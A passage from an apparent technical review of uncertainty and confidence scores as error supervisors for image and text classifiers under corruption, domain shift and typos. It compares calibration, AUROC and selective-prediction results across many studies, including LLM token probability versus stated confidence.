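*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and current image classifiers on ImageNet-C. The older ones became less well calibrated under corruption, as Ovadia and colleagues would have predicted, but the current ones had lower calibration errors on corrupted images than on clean ones. Some current classifiers, such as ConvNeXt, tend to be underconfident, which could explain the improvement. For example, if a network has 80% accuracy and 70% average confidence on clean images, and corruption lowers these figures to 57% and 55%, the gap shrinks from ten points to two, whether or not the confidence scores still separate errors from correct answers.

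Conclusions about calibration can also depend on the measure used. In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), researchers brightened and darkened 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 50%. A vision transformer was better calibrated than an older ResNet at every brightness by one measure, but by another, which network was better depended on the brightness.

*RAT* (2025) tested how well confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors under each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, using only clean images for validation. Its own score is the robust radius, roughly the distance an input must move before the predicted label changes. This score detected errors better than the baselines under every type of corruption. The softmax output is therefore not necessarily the best source of a confidence score on corrupted images, but the comparison does not measure how much worse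 each score became than on clean images.

CLIP's internal representations of images also bunch together as corruption gets more severe, both within classes and between them, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which credits the finding to earlier work by Bao and colleagues. If the representations of different classes are more alike, the model has less to base either a prediction or a score on.

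### Satellite images and the collapse of the gain

The strongest evidence against "always effective" comes from satellite and aerial images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Eight were pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline with random filters. The researchers kept the encoders fixed, trained a linear classifier on top of each with clean images, and applied clouds, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities. They used four datasets, with 10 to 45 classes of scenes.

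They then rejected the least confident 10% of predictions and measured how much accuracy rose. As severity increased, the average gain fell to zero. It went slightly below zero for the random-filter baseline under cloud and for three encoders pre-trained on satellite images (OLMo-Base, TerraMind and DOFA-Base) under sensor noise. There, the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones, so using the supervisor lowered accuracy.

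However, accuracy had also fallen sharply, from an average of 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. With sensor noise at severity 5 it was 8%, close to guessing. By the formula for the largest possible gain, rejecting 10% of predictions can raise an accuracy of a by at most a/9. That is nine points on clean images and less than one at an accuracy of 8%, so even a score that perfectly separated right from wrong predictions would have shown almost no gain there. This limit doesn't explain the negative gains, because it only restricts how large a gain can be.

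Lehmann and colleagues also report excess AURC, which compares a score with a perfect ranking. It too depends on accuracy, but we can account for this by comparing it with the excess AURC of a random score, which is −a ln a for a large test set with accuracy a. The next table shows the published averages beside this value.

| Condition | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from rejecting 10% | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random score |
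|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 5 points | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 4 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 2 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

Corruption made the confidence scores much worse at separating right from wrong, but more gradually than the vanishing gain suggests. On clean images, the scores were about a quarter of the way from a perfect ranking to a random one. At cloud severity 3 they were about halfway, and at severity 5 at least 70% of the way. These distances are lower limits, because accuracy varies between encoders and datasets, which makes the true values for a random score somewhat smaller. The excess AURC of a random score is highest at an accuracy of 37% and falls as accuracy drops further. This is consistent with the results for sensor noise, where excess AURC improved again at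 the highest severities. Lehmann and colleagues attribute that improvement to the collapse in accuracy, not to any recovery of the scores.

Confident errors were the main cause of the failure. Averaged over the corruptions, about 10% of predictions were wrong with a confidence above 0.9 on images whose internal representation had moved more than usual. The share was 14% for encoders pre-trained on satellite images and 6% for those pre-trained on ordinary photographs. The satellite encoders' representations also changed less when images were corrupted, so the classifier's input may have contained little sign of the damage. Lehmann and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because the two groups also differ in design and size, and because the representations of one satellite encoder, Panopticon, changed little, yet it was the least overconfident.

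The usual remedies for overconfidence did not help much. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling left the average calibration error of the satellite encoders practically unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after), which confirms what Ovadia and colleagues found. Ensembles brought small and uneven improvements. However, each consisted of five linear classifiers that used the same misleading representation from one fixed encoder, whereas Ovadia and colleagues combined complete networks, which can differ in how they process the image. A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents uncertainty about its own fit, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

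### Why the verdicts differ

The studies tested very different amounts of damage. Weiss and Tonella's hardest corrupted set reduced accuracy to 50%, while heavy cloud or noise reduced the satellite classifiers' accuracy to 15% or less. At its highest severity, the synthetic cloud covers almost the whole scene, and a person probably could not name the right class. When a classifier is right only by luck, no score can separate its right predictions from its wrong ones. Motion blur gives a better comparison because accuracy was still 47% at the highest severity. The ranking of right predictions above wrong ones had weakened by then but remained well above chance.

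The studies also differ in whether the supervisor can reject more images when conditions get worse. Weiss and Tonella fixed the threshold, so their ImageNet supervisor rejected 21% of unaltered photographs and 46% of corrupted ones. Lehmann and colleagues fixed the share of rejected images at 10%, so their supervisor could not have rejected more even if all the scores had risen. A fixed threshold is closer to how a deployed supervisor works, but it would still have let through the confident errors of the most overconfident satellite classifiers.

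The type of model probably matters as well. Weiss and Tonella's networks were trained end to end on their own task, whereas the satellite encoders were fixed and only the last layer learned the task. *ViLU* (2025) tested CLIP, without any task-specific training, on uncorrupted satellite images from EuroSAT, and CLIP classified only 36% of them correctly. A score based on its softmax output had an AUROC of 0.64, so confidence can do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones when a model does not suit the task, even without corruption.

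Which score works best can depend on the mix of corruptions. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, prove that one score can beat another within every group of inputs and still lose when the groups are combined. In one of their three-group examples, score A has an AUROC of 1 within each group, and score B has 0.71. On an equal mix of two groups, A still wins with 0.75. On an equal mix of all three, A falls to 0.67 while B stays at 0.71, because A is poor at ranking inputs from different groups against each other.

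They then checked how often this happens with four confidence scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score won in all four families of corruption, and on held-out images it also won for every possible mix of the families. When they grouped the images by the 15 individual corruption types instead, one score won in every group in 14 comparisons. Ten of these results held for every mix, three remained undecided, and the last reversed for one mix, by at least 0.05 in AUROC. So the mix usually does not matter when choosing between two scores on ImageNet-C, but a developer who expects mostly fog should still look at the results for fog.

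## Do the findings carry over from images to text?

Weiss and Tonella's comparison of supervisors covered only images. The nearest equivalent for text is their 2022 study of test prioritization, which used many of the same scores on three image datasets and on IMDB film reviews. Text could well behave differently, because blur slightly degrades every part of a picture, while a typo changes only one word. How much harm a typo does therefore depends on whether the classifier used that word.

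### Sorting test inputs by uncertainty

Weiss and Tonella checked Feng and colleagues' finding that DeepGini picks out misclassified test inputs better than older software-testing methods. They compared DeepGini with 38 other ways of sorting inputs for labelling: four uncertainty scores, ten versions of surprise adequacy and 24 versions of neuron coverage, which is based on the neurons an input activates. Chance in training can change such results, so they trained 100 networks per dataset. The review classifier was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

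A supervisor relies on the same order, so it cannot work well with a score that sorts inputs badly. But the study uses no thresholds, so we cannot tell from it how many false alarms a threshold set on clean reviews would cause on corrupted ones.

Every dataset has a nominal test set and a mixed one, which adds corrupted inputs to the nominal inputs. We can infer that half of the inputs in the mixed set are corrupted. In a separate retraining experiment, Weiss and Tonella took 20% of the nominal set and 10% of the mixed set to get the same number of inputs, so the mixed set must be twice as large.

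Weiss and Tonella use the average percentage of faults detected (APFD) to measure how early the errors appear. Random order gives an APFD of about 50%. The table shows averages over the 100 networks. For dropout, they used 200 passes and the variation ratio.

| Data | Test set | DeepGini | Dropout | Distance-based surprise | Mahalanobis surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | nominal | 98.2% | 97.4% | 92.5% | 89.9% |
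| Digits | mixed | 87.8% | 90.6% | 69.7% | 68.6% |
| Clothing | nominal | 86.4% | 83.7% | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Clothing | mixed | 72.4% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | nominal | 70.9% | – | 61.2% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | mixed | 68.9% | – | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| Reviews | nominal | 73.5% | 60.4% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| Reviews | mixed | 68.9% | 56.6% | 65.2% | 64.1% |

The other softmax formulas stayed within one point of DeepGini everywhere and, with only two classes, matched it exactly on the reviews.

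### How much of the fall comes from the ranking?

APFD depends on the number of errors as well as on the ranking, so these falls overstate how much the scores weakened. Suppose a test set has N inputs, of which m are misclassified, and let p = m/N be the error rate. The standard definition is

APFD = 1 − (average position of the misclassified inputs)/N + 1/(2N).

An average misclassified input has (m − 1)/2 other misclassified inputs ahead of it in the list. It also has (1 − AUROC)(N − m) correctly classified ones ahead of it, because 1 − AUROC is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Its position is one more than the sum of the two. Putting this into the definition gives

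APFD = (1 − p) · AUROC + p/2.

In the earlier ten-prediction example, classifier B's errors ranked second and fifth most uncertain, an average position of 3.5. Its APFD is therefore 1 − 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.70, which matches the formula's result of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.70. A perfect ranking reaches only 1 − p/2, because the errors cannot all rank first.

The retraining experiment includes each classifier's accuracy, so we can solve for the AUROC. The results are approximate because both inputs to the formula are averages over many networks.

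| Data | Accuracy, nominal → mixed | DeepGini | Dropout | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% → 94% | 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.71 |
| Clothing | 90% → 72% | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69% → 65% | 0.80 → 0.79 | – | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Reviews | 84% → 80% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.69 |

DeepGini's APFD on the reviews fell by 4.6 points. If the AUROC had stayed at 0.78, the extra errors alone would have lowered the APFD by 1.0 point, so most of the fall comes from a worse ranking. The same is true of the digits, where extra errors explain 2.7 of the 10.4 points lost. They explain about half of the fall on clothing and about two thirds on CIFAR-10.

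On a test set that mixes corrupted and unaltered inputs, a score can look better than it is by merely recognising corruption, but this could have helped only a little on the reviews. The accuracies imply that the classifier was right on about 77% of the corrupted reviews and 84% of the unaltered ones. A score that only told the two halves apart would therefore have an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.73 on the digits. Because we know the AUROC for pairs of unaltered reviews, we can also work out that pairs with at least one corrupted review average about 0.72. Corruption therefore weakened the softmax score on text but left it far from useless.

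The damage was mild, however, and lowered accuracy by seven points. For a similar classifier, the corruption tool's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists drops of six points at severity 0.1, nine at 0.3 and 23 at full severity. The study's results therefore don't show how the scores would rank badly garbled reviews.

### Dropout and neuron coverage on text

Dropout shows the clearest difference between images and text. It was slightly ahead of DeepGini on the mixed digits and clothing, but far behind on the reviews even before any corruption, at 0.62 against 0.78. It also took 364 seconds to sort a set of reviews, while the softmax formulas took 3.

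Ties may be part of the reason, since the variation ratio gives every unanimous prediction the same score. The study did not include a continuous score for dropout, such as mean softmax.

Ties cannot be the whole explanation, because scores without ties have also done badly. In their test on vulnerable program code, Wu and colleagues computed several scores from ten dropout passes. The correlation with correctness was 0.049 for the variance of the probabilities and −0.004 for mutual information, compared with 0.118 for DeepGini. Some scores in their toolkit reached 0.95, but these include measures of how well the predicted probabilities match the true labels, which a supervisor does not have at runtime.

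The AUROC of distance-based surprise hardly changed on the mixed reviews, so DeepGini's lead over it shrank from 0.09 to 0.05. On digits it had fallen from 0.93 to 0.71, so the digit results alone would have suggested the opposite. Distance-based surprise was also better than DeepGini for choosing reviews to retrain on, though the accuracy gains differed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

One version of neuron coverage ranks inputs by how many neurons have an activation above 0.75, with the highest counts first. On unaltered reviews, this ranking did far worse than random order, with an APFD of 26.5% and an AUROC of 0.22. Reversing it raises the AUROC to 0.78, equal to DeepGini's. The reversed ranking also matches DeepGini on the mixed reviews, at 0.74. So for this classifier, many strongly active neurons were a sign of a correct prediction. On unaltered digits, the reversed ranking would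 reach only 0.61. Developers who move a score from images to text should therefore check on labelled nominal data that it still ranks misclassified inputs ahead of correctly classified ones.

The corrupted half is worth analyzing separately. This should be possible without repeating several weeks of computation, because the study's reproduction package, Weiss and Tonella's *simple-tip*, includes the trained models and the computed priorities.

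### A second classifier as the fallback

Weiss and Tonella (2023) used supervisors on text to save money. A small classifier on the user's device labels each input first. If its confidence is above a threshold, the system uses that label. Otherwise, the system sends the input to a large remote model, which may cost money per request. A second supervisor then accepts the remote model's answer or raises a warning.

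For the film reviews, the local classifier had about 79,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). It used only the first 100 words of each review and a vocabulary of the 2,000 most frequent words, and it classified 79.4% of reviews correctly. The remote model was a version of GPT-3, an early large language model, with an estimated 13 billion parameters. It received two labelled example sentences with each review and classified 89.5% correctly. Its confidence score was the total probability of the words that stand for its answer, such as "Negative", "negative" and "bad".

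The other text task was to label reports on the programming site GitHub as bugs, requests for improvement or questions. This data is naturally untidy, since some reports are not in English and some are ambiguous even to experienced developers. The local classifier scored 71.1% and the remote one 82.3%.

The first supervisor was good at selecting which inputs to send to the remote model. On the reviews, the system was as accurate as the remote model alone when it sent 55% of them, and slightly more accurate when it sent 68%. Sending more than 60% of the GitHub reports brought practically no further gain.

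The next table compares the local classifier with one supervisor to the full system with two, both at a 10% false alarm rate. The two-supervisor rows use the settings at which the system sent 68% of the reviews and 70% of the reports to the remote model.

| Task | System | Accepted | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | local, one supervisor | 86% | 83% |
| Reviews | two supervisors | 87% | 94% |
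| GitHub reports | local, one supervisor | 84% | 77% |
| GitHub reports | two supervisors | 85% | 88% |

The rows for the local classifiers also show that a softmax supervisor can be weak on clean text. We calculate that it caught about 30% of the errors on reviews and a third of those on GitHub reports. In the same study, the supervisor of a small ImageNet classifier caught about half at the same false alarm rate. The text classifiers are small, so a better one might also have a better score.

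Weiss and Tonella ran all of these experiments on nominal data and write that someone should repeat them with outliers. They also chose the thresholds afterward, so the results do not show whether a threshold fixed in advance would keep its false alarm rate.

Typos can turn words in the local classifier's small vocabulary into ones outside it. If this lowers the classifier's confidence, the system sends more reviews to the remote model, which raises running costs, but the remote model may still interpret the misspelt words correctly. If the classifier's confidence stays high, the system returns wrong labels that never reach the second supervisor.

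Something like the second case happened in a question-answering task from the same study. Many of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, and for 63% of the inputs, neither model gave a correct answer. At a 10% false alarm rate, the local model with one supervisor was right on 39% of the answers it gave. The two-supervisor system gave more answers but was right on only 34% of them. Weiss and Tonella presume that wrong answers from the local model caused this, because tightening the second threshold cannot remove an answer that the first supervisor has accepted.

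### New topics, sources and wording

Inputs to a text classifier can also shift without any spelling mistakes. For example, a model trained on film reviews may receive reviews of kitchen appliances, or one trained on Wikipedia may receive social media posts.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on one source and tested it on a mixture of that source and others. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar sources. When its own probabilities were used to decide which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them while keeping 80% of its answers correct. It could answer 56% at the same accuracy when the decision used a second, small model, trained on examples from one outside source to predict errors.

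Added complexity does not always improve results. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks in IID, OOD, and Adversarial Settings*, compared several methods on 17 text datasets, and none consistently and considerably beat the maximum softmax probability. Dropout was the best method for recognising duplicate questions but did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, especially on unfamiliar data. Its poor result on film reviews therefore does not show that dropout works badly for text in general.

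More recent work suggests that thresholds carry over between sources less well than rankings do. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions about a text with probabilities instead of writing a reply. They used it to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and leaks of private data, in 44 collections of examples of other models' output. Without any training on these collections, Jev reached a median AUROC of 0.886. AUROC here measures how well Jev separates texts that contain the misbehaviour from texts that do not, rather than how well it separates its own right answers from its wrong ones.

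Jev's probabilities were less reliable. Its average probability did not match the rate of misbehaviour in each collection, and its median calibration error was 0.168, compared with the researchers' reference value of 0.074 for no real miscalibration. So a threshold that works on one collection can be too strict or too lax on the next. Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold on ten labelled examples from the new source. That helped where Jev had flagged too little at a threshold of 0.5, but slightly worsened results on the collections with the most trustworthy labels.

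Wording can mislead a classifier more than typos do. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models of the same type as Jev on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but in which one sentence often does not follow from the other. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". At every model size, miscalibration on these correctly spelt sentences was larger than the change that typos and other surface damage caused on ordinary ones. A test set like IMDB-C, which only damages words, would not reveal this weakness.

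### Two ways to get confidence from a language model

Developers now often classify text by prompting a general language model for the label. They can get a confidence score in two main ways. One is token probability, the probability the model assigns to the word or word fragment it outputs as the label, which is close to an ordinary softmax score. The other is stated confidence, a number the model writes when prompted to rate its confidence. Some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, which leaves only stated confidence or repeated sampling.

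Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared stated confidence with token probability in Qwen3-32B on four datasets of unaltered text. Neither was good at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.66 for stated confidence and 0.62 for token probability. We calculated 0.78 for a small trained transformer on film reviews, but Qwen3-32B's tasks were different and some were harder. Token probability did slightly better, however, on average accuracy over all rejection rates, at 0.723 against 0.713.

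This disagreement seems to be common. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. It also found that the way researchers set up the comparison can change which of the two scores looks better, even when the answers are identical.

Stated confidence has a more practical drawback for a supervisor. On short film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values. More than half of its predictions had a value of exactly 95%, so the supervisor has to accept or reject all of those together. A threshold that rejected 23.6% of the reviews gave 97.9% accuracy, while the next available threshold raised accuracy above 98% but rejected 39.7%. A developer who wanted a 1% false alarm rate might find no threshold close to that rate, as with the variation ratio of a small ensemble.

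Merdjanovska and colleagues reduce the problem by combining the two sources, using the probability of every digit the model could have written to compute the expected number. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is certainly 5, the confidence is 87 + 5 = 92 instead of 95. The short reviews then had 630 different scores, and rejecting 28.1% was enough for 98% accuracy. The average AUROC rose only to 0.67, so having more distinct scores made thresholds easier to set but hardly improved the ranking.

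Stated confidence can also stay high when a model is mostly wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) asked five models the same questions with differently worded prompts. On average, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, accuracy must have been 40% or lower, so these were hard conditions for the models. In the worst cases, the token probabilities were spread over several answers, a sign of real uncertainty, but the model still stated high confidence. A supervisor that read the token probabilities could at least have used that sign.

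### Typos and language models

Larger models withstand typos better. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another after typos were added to the sentence pairs at a rate of 20%. A model with 0.8 billion parameters lost ten points of accuracy and changed 17% of its answers, while models with four to nine billion parameters changed 5% to 8% of theirs.

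The small model's calibration error rose by only 0.03, a change within the margin of error. If the model had been overconfident and its confidence had stayed the same, its calibration error should have risen by about as much as its accuracy fell. Its confidence probably dropped along with its accuracy, as happened with the image classifiers on ImageNet-C. That would help a supervisor with a fixed threshold, but calibration figures alone cannot show whether confidence dropped more for the wrong answers.

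*Unsure but Certain* (2026) measured the ranking directly, though on school maths problems rather than classification. It tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in the words of an answer over several rounds instead of writing them from left to right. The AUROC between wrong and right answers was 0.67 on clean problems, 0.63 with real human typos and 0.58 with randomly swapped letters. The human typos left all numbers intact, and the model still solved 77% of the problems, but it solved only 37% with swapped letters. As with the image corruptions, the score became less useful when the corruption reduced accuracy more.

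The same study found that the model's internal state was more informative than its confidence. A score computed from that state had an AUROC of 0.78 on text with human typos, higher than the AUROC of the model's confidence on clean text.

Random typos in short messages did little harm to Jev. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), typing errors and mixed noise in English and Portuguese lowered its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, and missing Portuguese accents had no measurable effect. Laya, a competing model that the researchers had trained further on clean messages, was 1.2 points better than Jev on clean English and 2.3 points better on clean Portuguese. Under noise, that lead shrank to at most half a point, and with the heaviest noise in English, Laya was 2.7 points behind. Comparing the two on clean text alone would therefore have favored the model that typos hurt more.

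The researchers also searched for typos that would change Laya's decisions. A few typos were enough to change some confident decisions, and the confidence on the clean message did not predict how many were needed. Typos chosen this way are closer to an attack than to careless typing, and the researchers did not test them on Jev.

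## Is noticing a changed input the same as noticing a wrong prediction?

A supervisor might reject a review full of typos because the text looks unlike the training data, or because the predicted label is probably wrong. Researchers call the first task out-of-distribution detection and the second failure detection. The two tasks call for the same decision in only half of the possible cases:

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
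|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | Both: accept | Failure detection: reject. Out-of-distribution detection: accept |
| Changed input | Failure detection: accept. Out-of-distribution detection: reject | Both: reject |

If the classifier correctly reads a stop sign through a thin film of dirt, rejecting that prediction is a success in out-of-distribution detection but a false alarm in failure detection. If the classifier misreads a clean sign, accepting the wrong prediction is still a success in out-of-distribution detection.

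How much this matters depends on how often the classifier is right on changed inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by different factors. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals and on fewer photographs as the brightness rose. Now imagine a test set of 1,000 originals and 1,000 brightened copies, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector that rejects exactly the brightened ones. From the published accuracies we can calculate how it would do at failure detection:

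| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened photographs | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 46% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 37% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 29% |

The detector tells brightened photographs from originals without error, yet at factor 2 it misses a quarter of the classifier's errors and rejects almost half of its correct predictions. A perfect failure detector would do just as badly at telling brightened photographs from originals. At factor 2 it would reject 196 of the brightened photographs and 63 of the originals, for an AUROC of only 0.57.

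### Sixteen supervisors on four kinds of altered input

The comparison of 16 supervisors by Weiss and colleagues is a test of the first task. They used handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, with four network designs: a small convolutional network, a fully connected one, and two larger designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet. They trained each design five times. The supervisors had to separate nominal test images from four kinds of altered image:

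- ambiguous images, which the researchers generated
- adversarial images from four attacks
- corrupted images from MNIST-C and Fashion-MNIST-C
- invalid images, meaning clothing for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothing classifiers

They made the ambiguous images with autoencoders, each trained on two classes so that each class formed its own cluster in the compressed representation. They decoded points from the gap between the clusters. A point between the clusters for 3 and 8 can decode to a digit that people could read as either. They also put ambiguous images into the training data, so that the ambiguous test images would be hard to classify but not unfamiliar. The classifiers' first choice matched the label for 53% of the ambiguous digits, and one of their top two choices did for 98%.

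The AUROC in the next table is the probability that an altered image has a higher uncertainty score than a nominal one. Each figure is an average over the designs and training runs.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous: digits | Ambiguous: clothing | Adversarial: digits | Adversarial: clothing | Corrupted: digits | Corrupted: clothing | Invalid: digits | Invalid: clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
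| Maximum softmax | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Dropout, variation ratio | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dropout, mean softmax | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble, mean softmax | 0.97 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
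| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 | 0.57 | – | – | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Dissector | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
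| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Dissector trains small classifiers, one on each layer of the network, and measures how strongly their outputs support the final prediction. The remaining five supervisors add little, because the gap, softmax entropy and DeepGini stayed within 0.01 of the maximum softmax, and predictive entropy stayed within 0.02 of mean softmax for both dropout and ensembles.

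Distance-based surprise scored 0.85 on corrupted clothing images and 0.31 on ambiguous ones, while maximum softmax scored 0.71 and 0.91 respectively. The 0.31 means that the ambiguous images usually had lower surprise than the nominal ones. One possible reason is that images from an autoencoder vary less than real ones and so lie closer to similar training images.

Weiss and colleagues attribute the weaker softmax results on corrupted and invalid images to feature collapse. This happens when a network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same internal representation as a familiar one, so the softmax output looks normal too. Autoencoders trained on digits reconstructed clothing badly, which made invalid images easy to spot. But those trained on the more complex clothing images could also reconstruct digits, and their AUROC fell to 0.49.

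The results varied little between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.015. It is unclear whether they varied between network designs, because the preprint's appendix lists the same averages for all four designs, and only the standard deviations differ. This looks like a copying error.

These AUROCs measure how well a supervisor separates corrupted or invalid inputs from nominal ones, not wrong predictions from right ones. The difference is small for invalid images, because every prediction on them is wrong, but large for corrupted images, because the classifier still gets many of them right. In Weiss and Tonella's prioritization study, accuracy was 90% on nominal clothing and about 54% on corrupted clothing. At those accuracies, a perfect failure detector that scored every wrong prediction 1 and every right one 0 would have an AUROC of 0.68 for telling corrupted from nominal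 clothing, which is lower than 15 of the 16 supervisors achieved.

Which score looks best can also depend on whether the task is to recognise corrupted inputs or to find wrong predictions. On corrupted digits, distance-based surprise recognised altered images better than maximum softmax, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.78. For separating wrong from right predictions on a mix of nominal and corrupted digits, we calculated an AUROC of 0.71 for the same surprise score and 0.90 for DeepGini, although with different networks. On clothing images, surprise led by 0.14 at recognising corruption, but the two scores were practically level at finding errors.

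### Rulers on skin photographs

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) used the same networks to measure detection of both changed inputs and wrong predictions in one experiment on medical images. They compared confidence-based scores, which use the network's output layer, with feature-based scores, which use values from earlier layers. One dataset contained skin photographs, some showing a ruler, and the other contained breast ultrasound images, some with written annotations. They trained the networks only on images without these artefacts. Each test set combined held-out clean images with images containing the artefact, 250 for skin and 228 for ultrasound.

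The table shows AUROCs averaged over five training runs. "Artefact" means telling images with artefacts from clean ones, and "error" means telling wrong diagnoses from right ones.

| Images and network | Maximum softmax: artefact | Maximum softmax: error | Mahalanobis: artefact | Mahalanobis: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
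| Breast, ResNet-18 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Breast, VGG-16 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting artefacts but, on the ultrasound images, close to chance at detecting errors. Maximum softmax showed the opposite pattern. The other 14 scores mostly showed one of these two patterns. On skin photographs with ResNet-18, however, two of the twelve confidence-based scores were worse at detecting errors than the Mahalanobis distance. Anthony and Kamnitsas had tuned both scores on images with artefacts, and both were much better than maximum softmax at detecting artefacts, so the tuning may have improved artefact detection but worsened error detection.

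To find out why softmax scores missed the artefacts, Anthony and Kamnitsas edited every ruler and annotation out of the pictures by hand and compared the network's output on the original and edited versions. Some artefacts made the network more confident. They suggest that a ruler can, by chance, resemble a pattern the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis. They also cite a mathematical result that networks with a common type of neuron tend to be very confident on inputs far from their training data.

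Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither kind of score directly measures whether an input comes from a new source. Softmax scores measure uncertainty about which label to assign, which can be high even for a familiar input. Feature-based scores measure distance using features that the network learned for telling its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

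Even where useful features exist, the Mahalanobis distance also includes many irrelevant ones. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made results worse on others, so a developer would need examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance to choose the directions.

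### The case for counting errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that testers should judge a supervisor only against the classifier's errors. In their view, researchers study unfamiliar inputs because classifiers tend to do worse on them, which makes unfamiliarity a stand-in for error. Testers don't need a stand-in, because they can run the classifier on labelled images and check which predictions are wrong.

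Guérin and colleagues also object that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. Nobody can say at which brightness a photograph stops belonging to the training distribution. If a classifier is still right on 80% of the photographs at brightness factor 2, there is no obvious reason to draw the line there. Whether a prediction is wrong does have a definite answer, as long as the label is certain. But severe corruption can make the label uncertain too, and Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether an extremely bright picture of a dog should keep the label "dog".

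To test how well detecting unfamiliar inputs works as a stand-in for detecting wrong predictions, the researchers built 54 scenarios from three image datasets, two network designs and nine kinds of unfamiliar input per dataset. As in the threshold study by Dang and colleagues, these inputs were new classes, corruptions and adversarial attacks, with three of each. The researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even on new classes, where rejecting an unfamiliar image is always right, it caught less than 93% of the errors in at least half of the scenarios, because it accepted the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. On corruptions and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

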